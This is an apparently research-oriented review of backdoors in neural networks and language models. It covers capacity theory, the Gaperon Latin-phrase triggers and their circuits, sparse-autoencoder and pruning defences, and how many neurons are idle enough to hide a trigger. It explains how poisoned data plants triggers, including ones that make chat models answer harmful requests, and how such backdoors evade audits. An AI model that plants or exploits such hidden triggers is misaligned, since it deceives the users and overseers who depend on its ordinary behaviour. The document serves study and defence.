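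The loss of clean accuracy depends on having limited data. With few examples per dimension, the learned weights contain random errors that add noise to every score, and this noise more easily drowns out a weaker clean signal. With unlimited data, by their analysis, both the noise and the effect on accuracy vanish. They saw the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of small photographs, 5% of them poisoned. The theory doesn't cover such a network, so this is evidence that the pattern is more general, but not that the cause is the same.

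How much a backdoor changes the model's outputs on clean inputs also depends on what the poisoned examples contain. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that if clean data have no component along the direction of the poison, a linear model trained with the poison gives the same outputs on clean data as one trained without it. Their poisoned example lies entirely along the unused direction and contains no mislabelled clean input. In the worked example, it would be a point such as (0, 0, 5) with the label +1. Its score involves only w₃, and the scores of clean inputs involve only w₁ and w₂. Since the penalty is a sum of squares, one term for each weight, training splits into two separate problems. The clean problem has the same solution as before, although the norm of the weights still rises.

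### Cheap instead of free

A capacity of zero rules out backdoors that cost nothing. It says less about backdoors that cost very little. In the cube, a trigger that adds 20 to the third number works on every negative input with w₃ = 0.1, and the classifier gets 2.5% of clean inputs wrong. With a trigger of 200 and w₃ = 0.01, the error falls to 0.25%. No single trigger brings it to exactly zero, so the theorem holds, but a user who tests the classifier on a few hundred clean inputs would probably not notice. (Real inputs usually have limits, such as the maximum brightness of a pixel, which also limit the trigger.)

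Seddik and Seddik solved a model of this kind exactly. Each of its two classes is a bell-shaped cloud that gives some probability to every region of the input space, so no region is outside the data distribution. The classifier is one neuron that adds a squared term to an ordinary weighted sum. Training on clean data sets the squared term's coefficient to zero, but on poisoned data the coefficient becomes non-zero and the term detects the trigger.

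If the attacker poisons a small fraction π of one class, average clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². Effects proportional to π cancel in the average because the poison moves the two classes in opposite directions relative to the boundary, so one gains accuracy as the other loses it. Accuracy on each class should therefore change more than the average, as with the backdoored traffic-sign detectors, which did worse on speed-limit signs while their average accuracy hardly changed.

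Seddik and Seddik also compared the neuron with a purely linear classifier. When the attacker poisons 10,000 times fewer examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger 100 times stronger for the same success rate, while the neuron with the squared term needs a trigger only 10 times stronger. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of the same strength, the attack success rate was 15% for the linear classifier and 97% for the neuron. The attack did not affect either model's clean accuracy. A model that can learn new features thus seems to have more easily used spare capacity than the linear theory suggests.

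The VC dimension matters again once a small error on clean inputs is allowed. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker replaces a function with another from the same class. The two functions may differ on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs, but they must differ on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives either the old function with an ordinary input or the new one with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing time, the defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To see why, suppose a class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and only these inputs occur, all equally often. Changing the label of one input changes the function on 0.1% of inputs, and the new function is as ordinary a member of the class as the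 original.

Directions are used to different degrees, and one does not have to be completely unused to be useful to an attacker. Wang, Kundu and colleagues find that the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest, and Flynn and colleagues find that it points in the direction where clean data vary least.

### What carries over to networks

The definition of memorization capacity does not involve individual neurons, so the theory does not require any neuron to be silent. If a network's last layer computes its score as a weighted sum of activations, its capacity depends on how many dimensions those activations fill. In the four-neuron layer whose first two activations always had the same sum as the last two, the clean activations fill at most three of the four dimensions, so the last layer has a capacity of at least 1, although no neuron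 is silent. The same bound holds, for the same reason, if one of the four neurons is silent. The theory is about unused directions, and a silent neuron is an unused direction that lines up with a single neuron.

The difference d − s is only a lower bound on spare capacity. In the redundant layer, where neurons 1 and 2 respond to stop signs and neurons 3 and 4 to speed-limit signs, the clean activations span all four dimensions, so d − s is zero. But the weights (2, 1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2, −1) both classify every clean sign correctly. The first gives the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) a score of +1, and the second gives it −1. No clean sign produces that pattern, so the layer can give it either label without misclassifying a clean sign. The cube has no such freedom because its clean inputs reach the boundary on both sides.

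Several assumptions limit how far the theory applies. It assumes two labels, while the traffic-sign detector had three classes and the digit classifier ten. It also assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier and that the learner fits every training example, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that gets 10% of clean signs wrong. Manoj and Blum don't calculate the capacity of any neural network, and they point out that arguments based on the VC dimension don't explain why neural networks generalise. For a network with millions of weights, the formula would probably give a far larger number of poisoned examples than attackers actually use.

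The theorems also concern which classifiers exist and which one an ideal learner would choose, but gradient descent may find a different one. Training can therefore produce a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy even when one that doesn't is possible. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) placed backdoors along sparse directions in deep image classifiers and measured clean accuracy about 1.5 to 8 points below the original.

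Finally, capacity counts triggers and does not measure how complex the response to each one can be. All members of a memorised set get the same label. In the worked example, a trigger that swapped the two labels would need w₁ + 2w₃ to be negative and −w₁ + 2w₃ to be positive, which is impossible for any positive w₁. This is the two-label version of the digit problem, in which a fixed shift could not turn every digit into the next one. A linear classifier that can fit 80 triggers, each forcing one label, could still be unable to implement a single trigger that changes how it uses the input.

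## Where triggers sit inside language models

In Manoj and Blum's theory, a trigger forces a single label, but in a language model it can produce a much longer response, such as several paragraphs of French. The parts of the model that recognise the trigger and produce the response may be in different places. The clearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of open English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors for researchers to study.

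### Two Latin phrases in trillions of tokens

*Gaperon* (2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text. The developers planted two triggers during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase. One makes English text continue in French, the other in German. For each trigger, the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned documents through the training text, and training used each document once. Each document contains an English passage followed by the trigger and then a continuation in French or German. The trigger tokens made up about one in four million tokens of the 8-billion-parameter model's training text.

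The developers then added the triggers to 1,000 English documents from outside the training data. The 8B model switched to French in 98.9% of cases and to German in 98.3%. The smallest model switched in about 90% of cases and the largest in at least 99%. The number of poisoned examples probably matters. The training data of Apertus, another open model family, contained 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to trigger German responses. The released models did not switch reliably in preliminary tests reported in *LLM Forensics*.

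Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, published three studies of Gaperon's backdoors in 2026. Each study compares different inputs to the same poisoned model. None compares that model with a copy trained without the triggers, so the studies are evidence about where the backdoors are, but not about how they affected performance on the main task.

### Following a signal through the layers

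The 8B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each input token it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list twice. First, the layer's 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block that contains the neurons) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Attention only reaches backwards, so only the final position can use information from the whole input.

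Activation patching is a way to find out which of these parts carry a signal. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and store the activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with the trigger corrupted, for example by replacing its tokens with noise, so that the model continues in English.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the output of one part, such as a single head, with the stored output from the first run.

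If the third run moves back towards French, that part carried some of the trigger's effect. Let D be the average logit of a set of common French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Then

recovery = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D triggered − D corrupted).

Suppose D is 5 with the trigger, −1 with the corrupted trigger and 2.6 after patching. Patching the part has then recovered 3.6 of the 6 points, or 60%. If one head passes the signal to another, restoring either may bring back much of the same effect, so the percentages for different parts need not add up to 100. Patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the triggered one, tests whether the backdoor needs the part.

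### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues tested whether the triggers use the same attention heads that normally determine the output language (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026). They had another language model translate 1,000 English web passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then made two lists of heads for each trigger language.

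To find the trigger heads, they corrupted the trigger by replacing it with one of ten fake Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens in each word. They then patched in each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French continuation. To find the language heads, they left out the trigger and used the same passage as context in both runs, in French for the uncorrupted run and in English for the corrupted one. The continuation was French in both. Each list contains the ten heads with the largest effects.

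Lasnier and colleagues compared the list of ten trigger heads with the list of ten language heads using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 (3 of 17 heads shared) to 0.43 (6 of 14). In the 8B model, five of the ten trigger heads were also language heads for French, and six were for German.

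Chance would produce far less overlap. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, giving an expected index of about 0.005. The probability of sharing three or more is below one in ten thousand. This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to make a list, which favors the hypothesis. Both tests measure the probability of the same French continuation, so a head that promotes French words late in the network could appear on both lists however the signal reached it. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share the last steps of processing than that they share the whole pathway.

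The heads' positions also suggest that most of those on the trigger list act on a trigger that earlier layers have already recognised. The three shared heads that stand out for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers instead of single heads, they found that the information that the trigger was present had gathered at its last token within the first 12.5% of the model's depth, or about four layers.

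To test whether the shared heads are necessary, Lasnier and colleagues removed them and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. In German, this worsened predictions more than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. In French, it made no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several routes to French. If so, French has redundancy that German lacks, and removing a few heads can't show whether the French backdoor depends on them.

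### From nine tokens to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail, using 100 prompts. Each of the three Latin words is three tokens long.

Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token, the final position of the prompt. No head recovers more than about 3% of the effect alone, and the ten strongest together recover 20–25%. The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger, but on only 12% when Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens. When they reordered whole words instead, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five wrong orders, and 70% of the time when the words were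 fully reversed. The heads apparently recognise each word separately and then add up the evidence.

The signal then stays in the residual stream through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to classify residual-stream activations as French or English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, although corrupting the signal there stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English.

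The researchers say their evidence for this geometry is weak. They also estimated the French direction as the average difference between French and English activations, and found it well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the signal, different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions, so there was "no stable axis" for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes may also have detected the language of the text so far rather than the language about to come. If so, "English" was the correct output for a triggered English prompt. The experiments show that a defender who looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this backdoor, but not that the signal occupies an unused direction in the sense of the capacity theory, which would require that ordinary text never produces it.

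In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French. Restoring this block's output recovers about 62% of the effect. The next most important part, the attention in layer 17, recovers 22%, but that figure varies a lot between prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what layer 17 does. They found no positive contribution from any other single part of layers 8 to 30, although Lasnier and colleagues' strongest heads are in layers 27 and 30. The two studies corrupt the trigger differently and use different measures of French, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has reconciled the two sets of results.

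The trigger's effect passes through the final position. Corrupting the residual stream there, at any one layer, removes about 95% of the effect when the replacement comes from common English words, and over 100% when it comes from random noise. This is partly due to the model's design, since every prediction passes through that position in the last layer and corrupting it would disrupt any behaviour. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later heads could have read the trigger again from its other eight tokens. They evidently don't, so the trigger has no backup route, unlike the mechanism for ordinary French.

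Blocking the backdoor at this bottleneck can disrupt ordinary text, because the normal language signal passes through the same position. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted this position with random noise, 6 of the 10 outputs they inspected contained repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense instead of English. They did not measure the damage on a larger scale.

### Features that detect and features that control

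The third study, *LLM Forensics*, uses sparse autoencoders to break the signal into smaller pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation list, b is a fixed list, each d is a feature's direction and each h is how strongly that feature is active. Most h are zero. For example, if b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 2) can be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (1, 1). Training favours the second because it uses fewer features. The most successful French dictionary had 32,768 features for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

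The study scores each feature as a trigger detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that activate it). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The comparison inputs were ordinary training text and requests to translate into French or German, which rule out features that respond to any change of language.

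Near-perfect trigger detectors were easy to find at layer 15 of the 8B model, but most of them had little influence on the output. One feature of the attention output had an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and no valid removal in that run reduced the French rate. In the residual stream, adding one feature turned 89% of clean English prompts into French, and removing a selected set of features cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

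The circuit described by Kulumba and colleagues may explain the difference. By layer 15 the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream, so removing what that layer's attention adds does not remove the signal. These figures are the best from many training runs with different settings, so an auditor should not expect to match them. An auditor would also need to know the trigger, because the dictionaries with the strongest control were trained on text in which the researchers had raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%.

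German behaved differently. Removing trigger features cut the German rate on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German. German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text, so one possible explanation is that the model has a weaker command of the language. However, when the researchers trained autoencoders on text without triggers, they found a layer-15 feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The model can therefore be pushed into German from that layer, and the trigger features probably lacked the part that selects the language.

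The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that trigger recognition has its own component. When the researchers replaced the residual stream with the output of these trigger-free autoencoders, before removing any features, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. The autoencoders, trained on ordinary text, kept the directions that switch language but lost the signal that activates them, as would be expected if that signal lay partly in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The evidence is indirect because any sparse autoencoder loses some information, probably rare information first. The loss was also smaller at layer 26, where some trigger-free autoencoders preserved 75% of the French switching and 92% of the German.

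By the last layer, the trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary French. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of the inputs that activated it contained the trigger, for an F1 of 0.32. The feature mostly promoted common French function words. Removing the selected features did not reduce how often the model switched to French, which rose from 71% to 77%.

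Across the three studies, the model seems to recognise the trigger from a small and fairly specific signal assembled in its early layers, and it writes French with the components it already uses for French. Recognition may not need dedicated heads or neurons either. Nobody has shown that the early heads that gather the Latin words are idle on ordinary text, and they may well be the same heads that assemble any unfamiliar word from its pieces.

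### Backdoors added after pretraining

Most attackers can't poison a model's pretraining, but they can fine-tune a released model or edit its weights. Backdoors added this way may be more concentrated than Gaperon's. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single attention head in the most important layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, compared with the 3% that any one early head recovered in Gaperon. This comparison is only suggestive because the tests differ, and a head can be necessary for the effect without being able to restore it alone.

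*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that in models of 338,000 parameters, the backdoor depended on both the MLPs and the attention heads, but the attention heads could keep their weights from the clean model. When the MLPs were kept fixed instead, training took 50% longer and produced a much weaker backdoor.

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a defence on larger models that weakens the neurons that respond most to a trigger-like phrase. They tested it against four backdoor attacks that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Two of the attacks edit the weights directly and two use fine-tuning. Across five models and all four attacks, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9% by weakening about 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance on tests of conversation,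 programming and following instructions. A standard pruning method left the attack success rate at 29.9%.

These few neurons are active on ordinary prompts and more active with the trigger, which almost rules out the possibility that they form a small compartment the main task doesn't use. The selection rule accepts a neuron if its average activation is positive on ordinary prompts and rises by a set amount with the trigger, or if the activation changes sign. A neuron that is exactly silent on ordinary prompts meets neither condition.

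The strength of the intervention also matters. Li and colleagues multiplied the chosen neurons' weights by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor close to zero, the backdoor disappeared but performance on all three tests collapsed, while at 0.1 the backdoor was weak and performance nearly normal. (The paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its list of settings and 0.1 in its comparison of strengths, so it is unclear which one produced the main results.) The main task therefore also needs these neurons, but the model can still perform it when their weights are reduced.

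In these models, too, the trigger seems to release an ability the model already has. The model can already answer a harmful request, and the trigger appears to change only whether it treats the request as one to refuse. Li and colleagues compared the internal activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the middle layers of a Llama 2 model, the trigger moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones.

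### Four ways a feature can take part

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared backdoored models directly with clean ones, which the Gaperon studies could not do. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, with and without poisoned examples. Some of the poisoning was dirty-label, meaning the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its label to the target class, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs. The rest was clean-label, meaning the attacker adds the trigger only to examples already in the target class, so every label stays correct.

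Zeng and colleagues measured each feature's activation in a clean model and a poisoned model, giving each model both clean and triggered inputs. They sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the change of answer into four types. The table shows activations for one typical feature of each type. Its last two columns sum the counts for three triggers in a Gemma 2 model trained on news stories, so each column totals 180.

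| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label count | Clean-label count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

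Interaction features come closest to the dormant neurons of 2018, because they are nearly inactive until a poisoned model receives the trigger. They make up half of the dirty-label total but only about a fifth of the clean-label total. By contrast, the trigger turns off suppressed features, which the correct answer depends on. Liu and colleagues had suggested that a backdoor could work this way. Mixed features are always active and become more active with the trigger. Weight-modified features are stronger in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger is present.

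Even the interaction features may not be idle on other kinds of text. Zeng and colleagues took their dictionary for this model from Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders trained on the model's activations on general text, so each feature is there because some text activates it. If a feature is inactive on news stories, the fine-tuned task doesn't use it, but the model may still need it for something else.

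The clean models also show how much accuracy the backdoored models lost. On the news task and a film-review task, the 18 models with dirty-label backdoors, which relied more on separate features, had an average clean accuracy 0.1 points below that of the corresponding clean models, with some slightly above and some slightly below. All 18 models with clean-label backdoors, which relied more on shared features, were less accurate than their clean counterparts, by 1.1 points on average and 2.9 at most. This pattern fits the idea that sharing features reduces accuracy, but the two kinds of poisoning differ in other ways. Clean-label examples link the trigger to one class using labels that always match the text, so training may have had to distort the model's representation of that class to make the trigger strong enough.

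Zeng and colleagues also held suspicious features at the values they take in a clean fine-tuned model. This reduced the attack success rate to at most 15.4% in every case, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. The result supports the claim that a limited set of features carries each backdoor. However, they chose the features by how far their activations differed from those on a small clean sample, not by the four types, so the result doesn't test that classification.

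### Is a language switch a special case?

Gaperon's models learned French from their ordinary training data, a large part of which was French text. The 25,600 poisoned documents, each used once among trillions of tokens, could teach them only to link three Latin words to that ability. A second set of components for French would have helped little, so it is unsurprising that the trigger reuses the existing ones. This finding is weak evidence about a backdoor whose behaviour the model would have to learn from scratch.

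The other cases have the same limitation. Sorting a news story into the wrong topic uses a label the model already gives to other stories, and answering a harmful request uses knowledge the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way or need dedicated ones. The German trigger offers a partial test, because the models saw so little German. Kulumba and colleagues tried to trace it but got noisy curves they could not interpret. They suspect that the model's German was too weak for their method, so the result is not evidence that the German circuit is built differently.

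Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested a wider range of behaviours, using eight backdoors in six models, including two Gaperon models. The triggers switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in all capitals or all lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or its counterpart with Alice. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, by showing it text in which that trigger had no effect, and checked how this affected the other seven.

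Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In an 8B Llama model, removing the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this effect. In every model, backdoors triggered by fixed sentences stayed almost fully effective when the other kinds were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

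Bouger and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the other backdoors change how the model writes, while these two insert a particular sentence. That would fit a distinction between behaviours that adjust existing machinery and those the model has to store. But they did not locate the stored sentences, and writing a sentence of four common words takes little new skill. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the removal training may have partly taught the models to ignore that pattern. The models may also just have learned the fixed sentences more firmly.

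A better test would plant a behaviour that the model can't already produce and then look for it with the same tools. The nearest case so far is the digit-reading network in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, which had to learn to compute sums and products for its triggers. A backdoor of this kind would presumably need more capacity the more complicated its behaviour was, whereas a trigger that switches a model to French it already knows needs about the same capacity however much French follows.

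## How much of a language model is idle

The Latin triggers in Gaperon reuse parts of the model that serve ordinary French, so we can't tell from them whether the model also had unused parts. Unused neurons are the obvious place to start looking, but their number varies widely between models and between definitions of "unused".

### Dead neurons

Voita and colleagues (2023) studied the OPT models, which have plain ReLU neurons, and found that over 70% of the neurons in some layers never activated. These dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had a higher share of them. They suggest that early layers deal mostly with single words and short phrases, which are few enough that a big model can give many of them a neuron each. In the largest model, 5,351 of the neurons that did activate each responded to only one to five tokens, usually variants of one word such as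 "weather" and "Weather". Some of the neurons that never activated may therefore detect words that the test text did not contain.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) similarly counted dead neurons in one OPT model and four other model families, but only in the first, middle and last layers. They counted an OPT neuron as dead if its output was exactly zero on every input. The other models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their neurons counted as dead if their output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

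| Dead neurons (%) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 21.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last three families have gated neurons, and by this test almost none of these neurons are dead. But the test uses the same cut-off of 0.1 for every layer, whatever the layer's usual level of activity. Dewulf and colleagues used relative cut-offs instead and found dead neurons in gated models. They found roughly 5,630 in Rnj-1, about 1% of its neurons. Nearly all are in the early layers, and beyond layer ten fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer are dead. In Laguna-XS.2, another recent open model, about 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead on every collection of text they tried.

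Dewulf and colleagues attribute these dead neurons to Muon, a popular method for updating weights during training. A neuron that receives small corrections under Muon tends to keep receiving small ones, until it contributes almost nothing. When they trained their own models with a modified method, the neurons stayed active and the models made better predictions. If the same is true of Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, their neurons are idle because of the training method and could have contributed to the main task.

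Idle neurons don't always mean worse performance, though. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with a mild penalty on neuron activity. More than 99% of activations became zero, with a negligible effect on performance, and over 30% of the neurons stayed silent for a whole training step of about a million tokens. So the number of dead neurons depends partly on training choices that have little to do with how much the model needs to learn.

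### Gated neurons

The neurons in most current language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, each with its own weights, and multiply them after passing one through a smooth function:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

The sum g acts as a gate. At g = 2, SiLU gives 1.76, so the gate is open. At g = −5 it gives −0.033, and at g = −10 about −0.0005. The activation is exactly zero only if g or u is exactly zero, which almost never happens. According to *Prox* (2026), this design, called SwiGLU, is still the most widely used gated layer, in models including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

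A nearly closed gate doesn't guarantee a small activation. With g at −5, the activation is −0.1 if u is 3 but −1.0 if u is 30. The gradients on such a neuron are small rather than zero, so the argument that clean data can't change a dormant neuron holds only approximately.

Average activation, which Liu and colleagues used to rank neurons for pruning, is less reliable here than in a ReLU network. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that g and u can each be positive or negative, and the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A neuron that outputs 2 on half of all tokens and −2 on the other half has an average of zero, so pruning by average activation would remove it first.

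Even the small outputs of a closed gate can be important. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that suppressing negative values of g in 1% of the neurons in each layer, those with the highest scores on a statistical measure called the Wasserstein distance, made the models' predictions worse and sharply lowered their accuracy on grammar tests. Raising the prediction error as much with the lowest-scoring neurons required suppressing negative values in about 50% of each layer in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen. Some neurons that look closed are therefore needed for accurate predictions, while in a large share of the others the negative values have little effect.

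### Dormancy measured by effect

Because a gated neuron has no natural "off" state, researchers now test dormancy by silencing a set of neurons and measuring how much the model's predictions change. For every input, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let P(t) be the probability of token t before the neurons are silenced and Q(t) the probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions is

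KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If silencing some neurons changes these to 0.78 and 0.22, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.78) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.22) = 0.0203 − 0.0191 = 0.0012.

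If the probabilities change to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.19. In the first case the model still prefers "yes", so its accuracy would not change. KL divergence is therefore a stricter test than clean accuracy.

*Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, defines dormant neurons in this way. Zeng, Severi and colleagues silenced 128 neurons together in the last MLP of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model. The average divergence on ordinary inputs stayed below 0.001 in both. By a standard inequality, this means that the total probability of any group of next tokens shifted by at most 2.2 percentage points on average. In the 8B model, 128 neurons are about 1% of the more than 12,000 in that layer.

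They also found that a few such neurons could hold a triggered behaviour, in this case a short fixed output. In the 8B model, seven neurons were enough, and the behaviour appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs. In the 27B model, six were enough, and it appeared in 51.0% or 83.7% of triggered runs, depending on the version. It never appeared in test runs without the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the altered models' predictions diverged from the originals' by 0.002 to 0.018.

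An audit that examined model weights, without an original for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of unaltered ones. If 10 of every 1,000 models on a public site had been altered, the audit would flag about 9 of those and 96 of the rest, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The audit may still be useful as a first screen.

The 1% is far below the 68% to 82% of the last convolutional layer that Liu and colleagues removed from their image and speech classifiers before the backdoors collapsed. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers only had to stay accurate, while the language models had to keep nearly the same probabilities for every token. Zeng, Severi and colleagues also didn't look for the largest set of neurons they could silence under a looser limit. But part of the difference is probably real, because a language model has to continue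 any kind of text and so has more uses for a neuron than a speech network that only tells ten digits apart.

A neuron can fire and still have little effect on a model's output. In Rnj-1, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each late layer were dead by Dewulf and colleagues' test. If the Microsoft models are similar, most of the 128 neurons do fire, but their outputs make little difference. Some may be backups for other neurons. Silencing the whole set at once rules out that they only back up one another, but they could still back up neurons outside the set. Testing for that would require silencing those other neurons first, as with the backup heads in GPT-2-small.

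### A neuron needed once in 100,000 tokens

The size of the sample limits what a test for dormancy can show. Suppose the model needs a neuron on one token in 100,000, at random. The chance that a test of 10,000 tokens contains no such token is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

The neuron would therefore look dormant about 90% of the time. A test would need about 300,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

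Even if the test includes the right token, the average divergence can be too small to reveal the neuron's effect. Suppose silencing the neuron lowers the probability of a correct prediction from nearly 100% to below 1%, a divergence of about 5. If this happens on one token in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence is 0.0005, half the 0.001 limit that the 128 silenced neurons met.

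Real text makes the problem worse because rare words come in clusters. A million tokens of news may contain no chess notation, while one chess book contains thousands of examples. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only on the first few tokens of a text, so a sample of passages cut from the middle of documents would miss them. In the Microsoft study, the ordinary inputs used to measure the 128 neurons came from AI agents' runs on computer tasks, so a neuron needed only for Finnish poetry would have looked dormant.

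The same difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders, where counts over a single batch of text often mark rare but meaningful features as dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead only if it stays inactive over 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens.

A backdoor trigger can be rarer than that. In the Gaperon 8B model's training text, one token in four million belonged to a trigger, so a nine-token trigger appeared roughly once in 36 million tokens. A random sample of 20 million tokens from that text, about as many as Voita and colleagues used, would more likely than not contain no trigger. So even a sample of the model's own training data might not activate the neurons that respond to the trigger.

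### More features than neurons

The main theoretical reason to expect few idle neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. The idea is that a network can store more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

Two neurons whose outputs can be negative can store three features without confusing them, provided only one feature is present at a time. The features could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the activations are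 (0.5, 0.87) and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. With five evenly spaced features, even a single active feature produces false readings of 0.31 for the two nearest features.

In such a network, both neurons help represent almost every feature, so neither is idle. The network can still fit another feature, though it will interfere a little with the others. The interference is small if the new feature seldom occurs together with the others, as is true of most triggers.

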